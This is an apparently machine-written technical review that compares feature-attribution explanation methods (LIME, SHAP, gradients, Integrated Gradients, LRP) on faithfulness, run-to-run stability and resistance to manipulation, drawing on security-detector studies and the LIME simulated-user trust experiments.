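# Trustworthiness, resistance to manipulation and run-to-run stability as standards for ranking AI explanation methods

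## Explanation methods and the three standards they are judged by

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input and reports what led to the model's output. Most of the widely used methods give each feature of the input, such as an applicant's income, a word in a document or a patch of an image, a score called its attribution. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the output, and a negative one means that it lowered the output. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these scores to justify decisions to the people affected, to guide human reviewers and to show regulators that a system follows the rules.

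Some models need no separate explanation procedure. A lender who adds up a dozen weighted entries on a form can see from the weights why an application was refused. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Nobody can read a large neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees this way, so a separate procedure has to work out a post hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the decision.

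*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant called Alice. A neural network trained on German credit records, with 16 features per applicant, rates her a bad risk with high confidence, and she gets no loan. The explanation method SHAP ranks her credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three reasons. A second SHAP run on the same network and application gives her savings, checking account and credit history as the top three reasons for the same refusal. If Alice follows the first list, she should probably ask for a smaller loan, but if she follows the second, she should save.

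Either list might misdescribe the network. Either might also be an accident of random sampling, and a lender with something to hide might have arranged for the list to look harmless. Understanding how these problems can arise requires knowing how the methods compute their scores.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to feed it inputs and record the outputs. For Alice's application it works like this:

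1. Represent the application as a row of switches, one per feature. A switch at 1 keeps Alice's value, and a switch at 0 removes it. (In a text, 0 deletes a word. In an image, it greys out a patch.)
2. Turn off random sets of switches, thousands of times over, and convert each row back into a full synthetic application.
3. Run the model on every synthetic application and record its output.
4. Give each synthetic application a weight that shrinks with its distance from Alice's real one.
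5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to these weighted results. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the lender's model, $g$ the simple linear one, $z$ a synthetic application, $z'$ its row of switches and $\pi_x(z)$ the weight. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, with $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ a width that the user picks. A small $\sigma$ restricts the fit to near-copies of Alice, while a large one lets in quite different people. There is no guarantee that a straight-line model fits well at either width. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model bends sharply even close to the case at hand, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They also describe LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", a claim that later repeated-run experiments put under strain.

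### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are now the features. The payout is the gap between the model's output for Alice and its average output for a reference group. A feature's share, its Shapley value, is the average change in output when that feature joins the features already present, taken over every order in which the features could join. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a short forerunner of the SHAP paper, has the formula in its plainest form:

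$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{P!}\sum_{r}\Bigl[v(B_i^r\cup\{i\})-v(B_i^r)\Bigr]$$

Here $P$ is the number of features, $r$ runs over all $P!$ orderings, $B_i^r$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in ordering $r$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present.

In an invented example with two features, the model puts Alice's risk of default at 0.30 with neither feature present, 0.50 with her income alone, 0.40 with her loan duration alone and 0.80 with both. If income is added first, it raises the risk by 0.20 and duration then raises it by 0.30. If duration is added first, it raises the risk by 0.10 and income then raises it by 0.40. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives 0.30 for income and 0.20 for duration, which add up to the full rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

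Most models cannot score a form with blanks, so SHAP fills in the absent features from background data, a set of example applicants. To compute $v(S)$, it keeps Alice's values for the features in $S$, copies the remaining values from a background applicant, runs the model, and averages the results over the background applicants. The attributions therefore explain Alice's score relative to those applicants, and a different background set can change them even if the model and Alice's data stay the same.

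There is also more than one defensible way to fill the gaps. We can copy values in regardless of what is known about Alice, or draw only values that plausibly go with her known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. Copying is easier, but it can produce impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes a similar problem with LIME, which perturbs features independently. Copying and LIME therefore both query the model on inputs unlike any real data.

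Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. For each of Alice's 16 features, the sum covers $2^{15}$, or 32,768, sets of other features, and each set requires an average over the background data. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore evaluates a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, much as LIME does. It uses weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values. They showed that LIME's hand-picked weights do not have this property. Some kinds of model allow shortcuts. For example, if the model is linear and the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between Alice's value and the average.

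### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A neural network also allows a more direct approach, because software can compute how its output responds to a tiny change in each input. The plain gradient method takes that slope as the attribution:

$$a_i=\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $F$ is the network and $x$ the input. Many users multiply the slope by the feature's value.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show where the gradient method fails with a function of one variable, $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the method gives $x$ an attribution of zero, even though only $x$ could have raised the output. If income stopped affecting a credit model's output above some level, the method would likewise give a rich applicant's income an attribution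 of zero.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, the entire change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and they found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the right total.

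The baseline serves the same purpose as background data in SHAP, and the user has to choose it. A black image is the usual choice for images, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent. Both gradient methods also need a model with useful gradients, which rules out ensembles of decision trees because their output changes in jumps.

### Which methods draw random samples

Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, as defined above, give the same scores every time for the same network, input, baseline and number of steps, apart from rounding. LIME draws its synthetic applications at random. Kernel SHAP can draw at random twice, once when the user samples the background data and once when the program samples the sets of features. The effect of the second draw depends on the number of features. Hwang and colleagues allowed 1,024 sets per explanation. With 8 features there are only 256 sets,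 so the program can go through all of them and only the background varies. With Alice's 16 features there are 65,536 sets, so the program has to sample them and both draws can affect the scores.

A user can fix the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, and will then often get the same output every time. This hides the variation but doesn't remove its cause, because a different but equally good seed would still have given Alice a different list.

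### Trustworthiness, manipulability and instability

Trustworthiness is the degree to which an explanation deserves to be relied on for a stated purpose. A rough list of influential features may be enough for an engineer looking for a bug but useless to a regulator who wants to know whether a model penalises women. Whatever the purpose, trustworthiness requires faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation matches what the model computes. Trustworthiness differs from user trust, which is how much people actually rely on an explanation or a model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites evidence that people accept a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. Even a reader who examines an explanation and finds it odd usually cannot tell whether the model reasoned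 badly or the method described its reasoning badly.

Manipulability is how easily someone with a motive can make a method give a misleading explanation. Its opposite is adversarial robustness. The manipulator is often the explanation provider, the party that computes the explanation and hands it over. In lending, that is usually the lender who made the decision. A manipulator can alter the input, retune the model to change its explanations without changing its predictions, or choose background data that favors the explanation they want. A lender can also exploit the synthetic applicants that LIME and SHAP use, by building a model that discriminates among real applicants but not among synthetic ones.

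Instability is variation in the explanation when the same method runs again on the same model and input, as in Alice's two lists. It can occur without anyone intending it.

Several other kinds of variation look like instability but have different causes. Input sensitivity is the change in an explanation when the input changes slightly, such as when Alice's income rises by ten euros. Some of that change may be appropriate, because the model itself may treat the two applications differently. Similarly, a network retrained from another random starting point may reach similar accuracy in a different way, in which case a faithful explanation should change. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) studies the effect of retraining in language models by correlating the explanation from each retrained model with the average explanation from the others. To separate the effect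 of retraining from that of the explainer, Hwang and colleagues vary the training seed while holding the explainer's setting fixed, and then do the reverse. Instability proper is variation that occurs when the model and the case stay the same, so the whole difference comes from the explanation method.

Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value and so determines the minimum. The Shapley rule splits the output equally between the two inputs. Both sets of scores add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective". Finally, an explanation can change when a user changes the method's settings, such as the width $\sigma$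 in LIME. The online version of the VXAI review, at the German research centre DFKI, has a separate entry for sensitivity to settings, because a method that reacts strongly to them is hard to tune.

The field has no agreed vocabulary for stability. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, reserve "stable" for repeated runs and use "consistent" for similar inputs and for retrained models. Dembinsky and colleagues use "consistency" for repeated runs, as does *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) in its tests of LIME. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses "stability" for robustness to small random changes of the input, while the language-model paper uses it for similarity across retrained models. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, apply it to repeated runs, although the literature they review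 mostly applies it to changed inputs. Two of the founding papers use similar terms for requirements unrelated to repeated runs. Lundberg and Lee's "consistency" requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so as to rely on it more. Sundararajan and colleagues' "sensitivity" requires that a feature which alone changes the output get some credit. A reader therefore has to check what the experimenters held fixed before comparing one stability score with another.

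### Measuring agreement with top-k overlap

All these comparisons need a number for how alike two explanations are. People mostly read explanations as short ranked lists, so a common choice is top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that two explanations have in common. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) introduced it as "feature agreement", after practitioners said that differing top features were a key part of what they meant by disagreement. In symbols,

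$$\text{overlap}_k=\frac{|T_k(E_1)\cap T_k(E_2)|}{k}$$

where $T_k(E)$ is the set of the top $k$ features in explanation $E$.

Take two invented lists for one loan application:

- Explanation 1: credit amount, loan duration, savings, age
- Explanation 2: loan duration, credit amount, checking account, savings

The overlap between the lists depends on $k$, so an overlap figure means little without it. At $k=1$ the overlap is 0, because the lists lead with different features. At $k=2$ it is 1, because both lists contain credit amount and loan duration. At $k=3$ those are still the only shared features, so the overlap falls to 2/3, or about 0.67. At $k=4$ the lists also share savings, and it rises to 0.75.

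The measure ignores order within the top group. It also ignores sign, so a feature that counts for Alice in one explanation and against her in the other still registers as agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) sets out stricter variants. One of them, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and would give the pair above a score of 0 at $k=3$. Hwang and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which is related to top-k overlap but divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both top groups. It gives the same pair 2/4, or 0.5, at $k=3$.

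Two randomly ordered lists share by chance an average of $k/d$ of their top $k$ features, where $d$ is the total number of features. With 16 features and $k=3$, that is about 0.19. Alice's two lists have an overlap of 0, which would happen about half the time with two random triples from 16 features. Her explanations therefore agree no better than random lists would. Her case is one example chosen to illustrate the point, though, and doesn't show how common such cases are.

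### Why stability and resistance to manipulation are not enough

A method that returned the same explanation for every applicant and every model (income 0.5, loan duration 0.3, savings 0.2 and zero for everything else) would get a perfect score on any test that measures only how much explanations change. Its instability would be zero, and its top-3 overlap across runs would always be 1. Its explanation would stay the same after small changes to an application, and an attacker could not alter it by doctoring the input or retuning the model.

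It is also worthless, because it doesn't depend on the model. If a lender refuses people by postcode, the explanation still puts income first, so the lender could use it to hide the real reason. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point with an explanation that finds the same concept in every input. One of the tests they catalogue would detect such an explanation by scrambling the network's internal weights and checking whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

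The reverse implication holds in a limited sense. Conti and colleagues prove that if a method's random scores settle on the true importances of the features, and those importances differ, then the method reaches the highest possible value on their measure of stability. But a method can reach that value without its scores settling on the true importances, and this happens with methods in real use as well as invented ones. For example, the plain gradient always gives the same zero at $x=2$.

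### How the VXAI review groups evaluation measures

Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that proposed a measure for evaluating explanations, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and linked each group to one or more of seven qualities that an explanation should have. Parsimony means that the explanation is short, and plausibility means that it fits human expectations. Coverage means that every case gets an explanation, and efficiency means that the method needs little computation and is widely applicable. Fidelity is another name for faithfulness, consistency means that explanations agree across repeated runs, and continuity means that similar cases get similar explanations. The review leaves out measures that rely on human judges.

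Fidelity is the most commonly addressed standard, with eighteen groups addressing it directly and three more in part. One of them, with 75 publications, removes or alters features in the order of their attributions and records how the model's output changes. The largest group overall, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a known or human-annotated answer, though comparison with human annotations is closer to a test of plausibility. Consistency has only two groups of its own, one for repeated runs (11 publications) and one for changed settings (6). One reason given for the small number is that consistency is straightforward to measure.

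The review has no separate heading for manipulation. It defines continuity to include both innocent and malicious changes, so it groups attacks through the input (10 publications) and attacks through the model (4) with ordinary input sensitivity (19). Compare-xAI, an earlier benchmark that the review discusses, separated attacks from ordinary sensitivity and called weakness against attack "fragility".

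The review also gives a rough order of importance, to be adapted to the application. Fidelity comes first, because without it an explanation can be arbitrary. Consistency and continuity come next, as "not as crucial, but still important", followed by parsimony and plausibility, then coverage and efficiency. Instability and manipulability rank equally, since one falls under consistency and the other under continuity, and the review gives no reason to weigh one above the other.

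## A ranking of six explanation methods for security software

While Dembinsky and colleagues ranked the qualities that an explanation should have, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues ranked explanation methods in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019, revised 2020). They ran six methods on four detectors of malware and software flaws and graded each method on six criteria. One criterion is resistance to attack, which the VXAI review includes under continuity. Treating it separately suits computer security, because malware writers gain if an analyst reads a wrong explanation.

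### The detectors and the methods

All four detectors are neural networks that Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt from earlier papers:

- Drebin+ looks for Android malware, using thousands of yes-or-no features such as the permissions an app requests.
- Mimicus+ looks for malicious PDF files, using 135 features such as the presence of JavaScript.
- DAMD also looks for Android malware but works on an app's raw bytecode, so one app can have as many as 520,000 features.
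- VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, in snippets of 50 tokens.

Four of the six methods are LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The fifth, LEMNA, comes from security research. It works like LIME, except that the simple model it fits is a weighted mixture of $K$ linear ones (three in these experiments):

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j\,(\beta_j\cdot x+\epsilon_j)$$

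Here $\pi_j$ is the weight of the $j$-th linear model, $\beta_j$ holds its coefficients and $\epsilon_j$ is random noise. A mixture can follow a curved decision boundary. LEMNA also pushes the coefficients of neighbouring features to be similar, which makes some sense for program code, where adjacent instructions work together.

The sixth method is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. It starts with the network's output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it, until the whole score sits on the input features. The total stays the same from each layer to the next:

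$$\sum_{i} R_i^{(l)}=\sum_{j} R_j^{(l+1)}$$

where $R_i^{(l)}$ is the share of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $j$ runs over the units of the next layer. LRP needs the network's weights and draws nothing at random. Warnecke and colleagues call LRP and the two gradient methods white-box, because they use the inside of the network. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are black-box methods, which need only its outputs.

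Ranking the six methods is useful because they give different explanations. On VulDeePecker, each method picked a different set of top ten features. One snippet copies 100 characters into a buffer made for 50. Integrated Gradients highlights the call that fills the source text, while LIME highlights the call that copies it and marks the filling call as evidence against a vulnerability.

### Six criteria

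The first two criteria are general, and the other four are meant for security.

- Descriptive accuracy is how fast the detector's score for its original verdict falls when the experimenters blank out the top-ranked features, one after another. With $k$ features blanked it is $f_N(x\mid x_1=0,\dots,x_k=0)_c$, where $f_N$ is the network and $c$ the original verdict. A small area under this curve means that the method found features the network relies on.
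- Descriptive sparsity is how much of the explanation sits near zero. After scaling all scores to lie between −1 and 1, Warnecke and colleagues compute the share of features within a distance $r$ of zero, for every $r$ from 0 to 1. A large area under that curve means that few features stand out, so an analyst has less to read.
- Completeness means that the method can produce a usable explanation for every possible input.
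- Stability means that the explanation does not vary between runs, measured by top-k overlap.
- Efficiency means that the explanation arrives without holding up an expert's normal work.
- Robustness means that an attacker cannot use a small change to the input to cut the explanation loose from the prediction.

Descriptive accuracy is a test of faithfulness, and stability is the absence of what the previous section called instability. Robustness is narrower than resistance to manipulation in general, since the definition covers only attacks through the input. (In their discussion, though, Warnecke and colleagues also count an attack in which the owner builds a deceptive model.)

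Averaged over the four detectors, their results were:

| Method | Accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Complete | Stability | Seconds per explanation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | no | 0.353 | 0.21 | lowest grade |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | no | 0.289 | 180 | lowest grade |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | no | 0.279 | 4.8 | lowest grade |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | yes | 1.000 | 0.005 | lowest grade |
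| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | yes | 1.000 | 0.3 | lowest grade |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | yes | 1.000 | 0.05 | lowest grade |

Integrated Gradients and LRP are the most accurate methods, and their lead is widest on DAMD. Their areas under the curve there are about 0.50, compared with 0.86 or more for every other method (lower is better), and only their top features substantially affected the verdict. Their explanations are also sparse. For one malicious app, LRP scored 14 features above 0.2, while LEMNA scored 2,048 above that threshold.

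The black-box methods fail on completeness because they can identify the relevant features only if some of their synthetic inputs get the opposite verdict from the original. Warnecke and colleagues set the minimum at 5% of the synthetic inputs. On average, a third of the inputs being explained fell short of it, ranging from 7% on VulDeePecker to 66% on Drebin+. Most of the failures are benign inputs, since blanking a few features easily makes a malicious app look harmless but rarely makes a harmless app look malicious. For one benign app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. Malware that slips past a detector is also classified as benign, so an analyst investigating how it got through could well get an empty explanation.

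Warnecke and colleagues write that the white-box methods do better on every criterion, which is a little too strong. Plain gradients are slightly less accurate than LIME. The text puts Integrated Gradients and LRP at under 50 milliseconds, but by their own table Integrated Gradients takes 0.3 seconds, longer than LIME. (LIME's time leaves out making the synthetic inputs and running the detector on them, so the true order may be the other way round.)

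### Stability over three runs

To measure stability, Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times on the same inputs and averaged the overlap between runs in the top 10 features, or the top 50 for DAMD. The three white-box methods scored 1.0 in every case. The last column below gives the overlap expected between two random lists.

| Detector | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
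| Drebin+ | 0.480 | 0.421 | 0.257 | near 0 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.411 | 0.07 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.440 | 0.20 |
| DAMD | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.007 | near 0 |

No black-box method reached a stability score of 0.5 on any detector, so more than half of the top features typically changed from one run to the next. On DAMD, two LIME runs shared about two of their top 50 features, and two runs of LEMNA or SHAP shared fewer than one on average. The VulDeePecker scores are similar to the Mimicus+ scores but indicate less stability, because two random top-ten lists drawn from only 50 tokens would already share a fifth of their entries on average.

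### How the grades add up

Warnecke and colleagues used the averages for each criterion to give every method one of three grades. The top grade went to the best method and any with similar performance, the lowest to the worst method and any that did equally badly, and the middle grade to the rest. They set no numerical cut-off for "similar". A method's overall rating is its six grades listed side by side, with no weights or total. From these ratings, they concluded that Integrated Gradients and LRP are the best methods overall.

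Warnecke and colleagues graded robustness differently, relying on published attacks instead of running their own. In one kind of attack, small input changes alter a white-box method's explanation but not the model's prediction. In the other, a biased model looks harmless in the explanations from LIME and SHAP. Nobody had attacked LEMNA, but they reasoned that the second kind would also work on it because it relies on perturbations too. They gave all six methods the lowest grade for robustness.

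Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes little, and conclude that robustness "is difficult to assess". The attacks need access to parts of the victim's system, and most were designed for images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an invisible amount. An Android app, however, either requests a permission or doesn't, and changing its bytecode may break it. The lowest grade therefore means that someone had broken the method, or a similar one, in some setting. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

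Because all six methods have the same robustness grade, that grade cannot affect their order. Suppose a reader gives each criterion a weight $w_c$ and adds up the grades. The difference between methods A and B is then

$$\sum_{c} w_c\,\bigl(g_c(A)-g_c(B)\bigr)$$

where $g_c$ is the grade on criterion $c$. For robustness the bracket is zero, so its weight drops out. If the weights have to add up to one, a larger weight on robustness shrinks all the other differences in proportion, and the order is still the same. A reader who thinks manipulation is the only thing that matters gets a six-way tie.

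So nobody can use this ranking to argue that manipulability should have more or less weight than instability. The tie does not rest on measurements. If measured attacks had succeeded 90% of the time against LIME and 10% of the time against LRP, for example, the weight given to manipulability would matter a great deal.

### Does the recommendation hold up?

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP for security work in general. For people without access to the model, they recommend either LIME or copying the model and explaining the copy.

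The perfect stability scores of Integrated Gradients and LRP add little to the case for recommending them. Neither method uses randomness, so three runs should give the same result. The constant explanation from the previous section would also score 1.0. But the recommendation holds without the stability column, because the two methods still have the best accuracy and sparsity and handle every input.

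The sampling methods, LIME and LEMNA, got their low scores with only 500 perturbations. On DAMD, that means estimating up to 520,000 coefficients from 500 observations. A regression cannot determine that many unknowns from so little data, so different samples will almost inevitably favour different features, and near-zero overlaps are to be expected. Sample size explains less on Mimicus+, where 500 perturbations exceed the 135 features and LIME still reached only 0.446. Warnecke and colleagues did not repeat the test with more perturbations, so it is unclear how much that would reduce the instability. Doing so would take a lot of computing time in some cases, since LEMNA already needed about an hour for the largest DAMD app.

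The most serious limit is that LRP needs access to the detector's weights. A developer debugging a detector has them, but an outside auditor often doesn't, and neither does a customer who sends files to a remote service. One workaround is to train a new network on the detector's predictions and run LRP on that copy. Warnecke and colleagues tested this on Drebin+ and Mimicus+ by comparing LRP's top ten features for the copy and the original. The overlap was about 0.7 for Drebin+ and 0.55 for Mimicus+. They judged this better than the black-box methods, but it means that up to half of the list describes the copy and not the detector under audit. Copying also assumes that the auditor can query the detector without limit.

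An auditor could instead ask the vendor to run Integrated Gradients and send the results. But the vendor has a reason to doctor them, and the method's determinism helps only if the auditor can rerun it on the same weights.

### Later rankings in security

Later work mostly supports the 2020 ranking on accuracy. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, compared nine methods on system logs, malware and doctored images. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method closely related to LRP that measures everything against a reference input, identified the relevant features better than LIME and SHAP. The researchers also interviewed security experts, who found the explanations hard to use, and they warn that explanations can score well even when they are full of irrelevant features.

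Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, treated the superiority of white-box methods as settled, citing Warnecke and colleagues among others. They compared 20 such methods on a network that detects web addresses generated by malware, and graded them on fidelity, sparsity, stability and efficiency, but not robustness. Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP were in the top five. The explanations also helped reveal shortcuts in the network. When Drichel and Meyer put "www." in front of malicious addresses that the network had detected, it missed 74% of them.

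Not all developers have followed the advice. *eDySec* (2026), a detector of malicious Python packages, includes Integrated Gradients but keeps SHAP and LIME as its core explainers, partly because they work with any model. An explainer's speed also depends on the model. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) reports that SHAP took 1.1 milliseconds per explanation and LIME took 24.4 on an ensemble of decision trees. On the neural networks tested in 2019, SHAP was over twenty times slower than LIME.

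A later test reproduced only some of the stability results. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the top-10 overlap test with two random seeds on five datasets. Integrated Gradients again scored 1.0, and LIME and SHAP again scored lower, LIME between 0.116 and 0.560 and SHAP between 0.170 and 0.771. But SHAP was more stable than LIME on all five datasets, whereas LIME had been more stable on all four datasets in the earlier tests.

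The PDF data allow the clearest comparison because both groups used the same kind of 135 features. Warnecke and colleagues ranked LIME first at 0.446, followed by SHAP at 0.411 and LEMNA at 0.304. Shreekumar and colleagues ranked LEMNA first at 0.381, followed by SHAP at 0.170 and LIME at 0.116, not far above the 0.07 for random lists. It is hard to know what reversed the order, because one group converted the features to yes-or-no values while the other kept them as numbers, and their networks also differed. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020), a comparison on Android malware, also found SHAP relatively stable and LEMNA poor. In all this work, sampling methods are less repeatable than deterministic ones, but the order among the sampling methods seems to depend on the set-up.

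An explanation method can also give repeatable results because it relies on unrealistic inputs. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) tested LIME on 12 combinations of model and dataset. In six of them, LIME picked exactly the same top features in every run. Its synthetic inputs included traffic that cannot exist, such as a connection that does not use the TCP protocol but carries TCP-only flags. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues drew synthetic traffic from realistic values and repaired such violations, the average agreement in those six cases, measured by Jaccard score rather than top-k overlap, fell from 1.0 to 0.575. They changed the sampling and added the repairs together, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the drop.

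Their faithfulness results also differ from the 2020 ranking. On neural networks, SHAP's attributions correlated best with the effect of replacing top features (0.63), followed by those of Integrated Gradients (0.57), DeepLIFT (0.51) and LIME (0.28). SHAP had come last in Warnecke and colleagues' accuracy test. With the protocol rules applied, DeepLIFT overtook Integrated Gradients, and LIME's correlation dropped to −0.07. Neither study's result refutes the other's, because the two studies used different data, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced features with their average while Warnecke and colleagues blanked them. Still, Integrated Gradients' lead on accuracy looks less general than it did in 2020.

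Even deterministic methods can give unstable results. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) applied the same six criteria to Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT on three network traffic datasets. All three methods scored 1.0 on stability when explaining a single case. Analysts also want overall lists of what a detector relies on, which come from averaging over many cases. On one dataset, the overlap between such lists was only 0.55 for Integrated Gradients and 0.65 for LRP. Arreche and Abdallah attribute this to chance differences between the collections of cases.

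Arreche and Abdallah also tested robustness by experiment, which Warnecke and colleagues had not done. They adapted the deceptive-model attack on LIME and SHAP, in which a model secretly relies on one feature but is designed to make the explanation show an irrelevant random feature instead. Over 100 trials per dataset, they counted how often the real feature stayed in the top three. Integrated Gradients did best overall, slightly ahead of LRP, and the white-box methods generally did better than LIME and SHAP had in the group's earlier study. This is weak evidence for breaking the six-way tie, because the attack exploits synthetic inputs, which LIME and SHAP depend on far more than the white-box methods do, and Arreche and Abdallah did not run the attacks designed for white-box methods. They advise against using any of the three white-box methods in production yet, partly because an attacker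 could swap or distort the explanations.

Shreekumar and colleagues ran narrower robustness experiments in 2026, altering phishing data to change the explanation but not the prediction. After the attack, LIME's explanations had a cosine similarity of only 0.131 to the originals (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.754 for the self-explaining network they propose. They did not attack Integrated Gradients in this test, and they say the result does not establish robustness against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

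Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that attacks can change SHAP's attributions even when predictions remain stable. In their clearest case, a tree ensemble for phishing detection kept nearly all its accuracy while its explanations changed. However, the attack targeted the predictions, and on this model it was little more than random noise, so the result shows sensitivity to input changes more than vulnerability to manipulation. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for connected devices, likewise treats adversarial robustness and stability under harmless changes as separate constructs.

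El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test attacks on explanations, but they propose a different way to combine criteria. They keep a separate result for each criterion and require adequate evidence on every one that matters for the intended use, so speed or repeatability cannot make up for a failure elsewhere. Under this rule, even a tie can matter, because applying it to the 2020 grades would keep the six methods in the same order but rule them all out wherever someone has a motive to attack the explanation.

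## Experiments on whether people trust the right explanations

Warnecke and colleagues graded six explanation methods without asking anyone to read an explanation and act on it. A method can do well on all their criteria and still lead readers to rely on a bad model, so other researchers have measured trust directly. This requires a record of what people trusted and independent knowledge of what they should have trusted.

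*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted if it results from the model's trustworthiness. In principle, researchers can test this by making the model worse and seeing whether people trust it less. *Whether to trust* (2024) describes this kind of manipulation as hard to carry out in the real world, and the literature on measuring warranted trust as limited. The experiments below use artificial settings, in which the experimenters know from the start which predictions, models or answers are bad.

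### Simulated users in the LIME paper

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on simulated readers. They trained four kinds of model to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, with 1,600 reviews of each type for training and 400 for testing. Then they picked a quarter of the features at random and declared them untrustworthy, as if every reader knew that these words should not count. Each test review went through three steps:

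1. An oracle, a procedure with access to the right answer, removes the untrustworthy words. If the model's prediction changes, the oracle labels the prediction untrustworthy.
2. An explanation method lists up to ten words behind the prediction.
3. A simulated user, who has only the explanation to go on, decides whether to trust the prediction.

The score is F1, which combines two proportions:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

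Here $P$ is the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust, and $R$ is the share of deserving predictions that the user trusted. LIME had three competitors. Parzen fits one smooth approximation to the whole model and uses its slope at the review in question. Greedy deletes the most influential words until the prediction flips or ten words are gone. Random picks words blindly. The averages over 100 runs, in percent, with books before the slash and DVDs after it, were:

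| Method | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 96.6 / 96.6 | 94.5 / 91.8 | 96.2 / 96.1 | 96.7 / 95.6 |
| Parzen | 84.0 / 87.0 | 87.6 / 81.7 | 94.3 / 94.2 | 92.3 / 87.3 |
| Greedy | 53.7 / 52.4 | 47.4 / 58.1 | 45.0 / 46.6 | 53.3 / 55.1 |
| Random | 14.6 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 14.3 | 14.7 / 14.5 | 14.7 / 14.4 |

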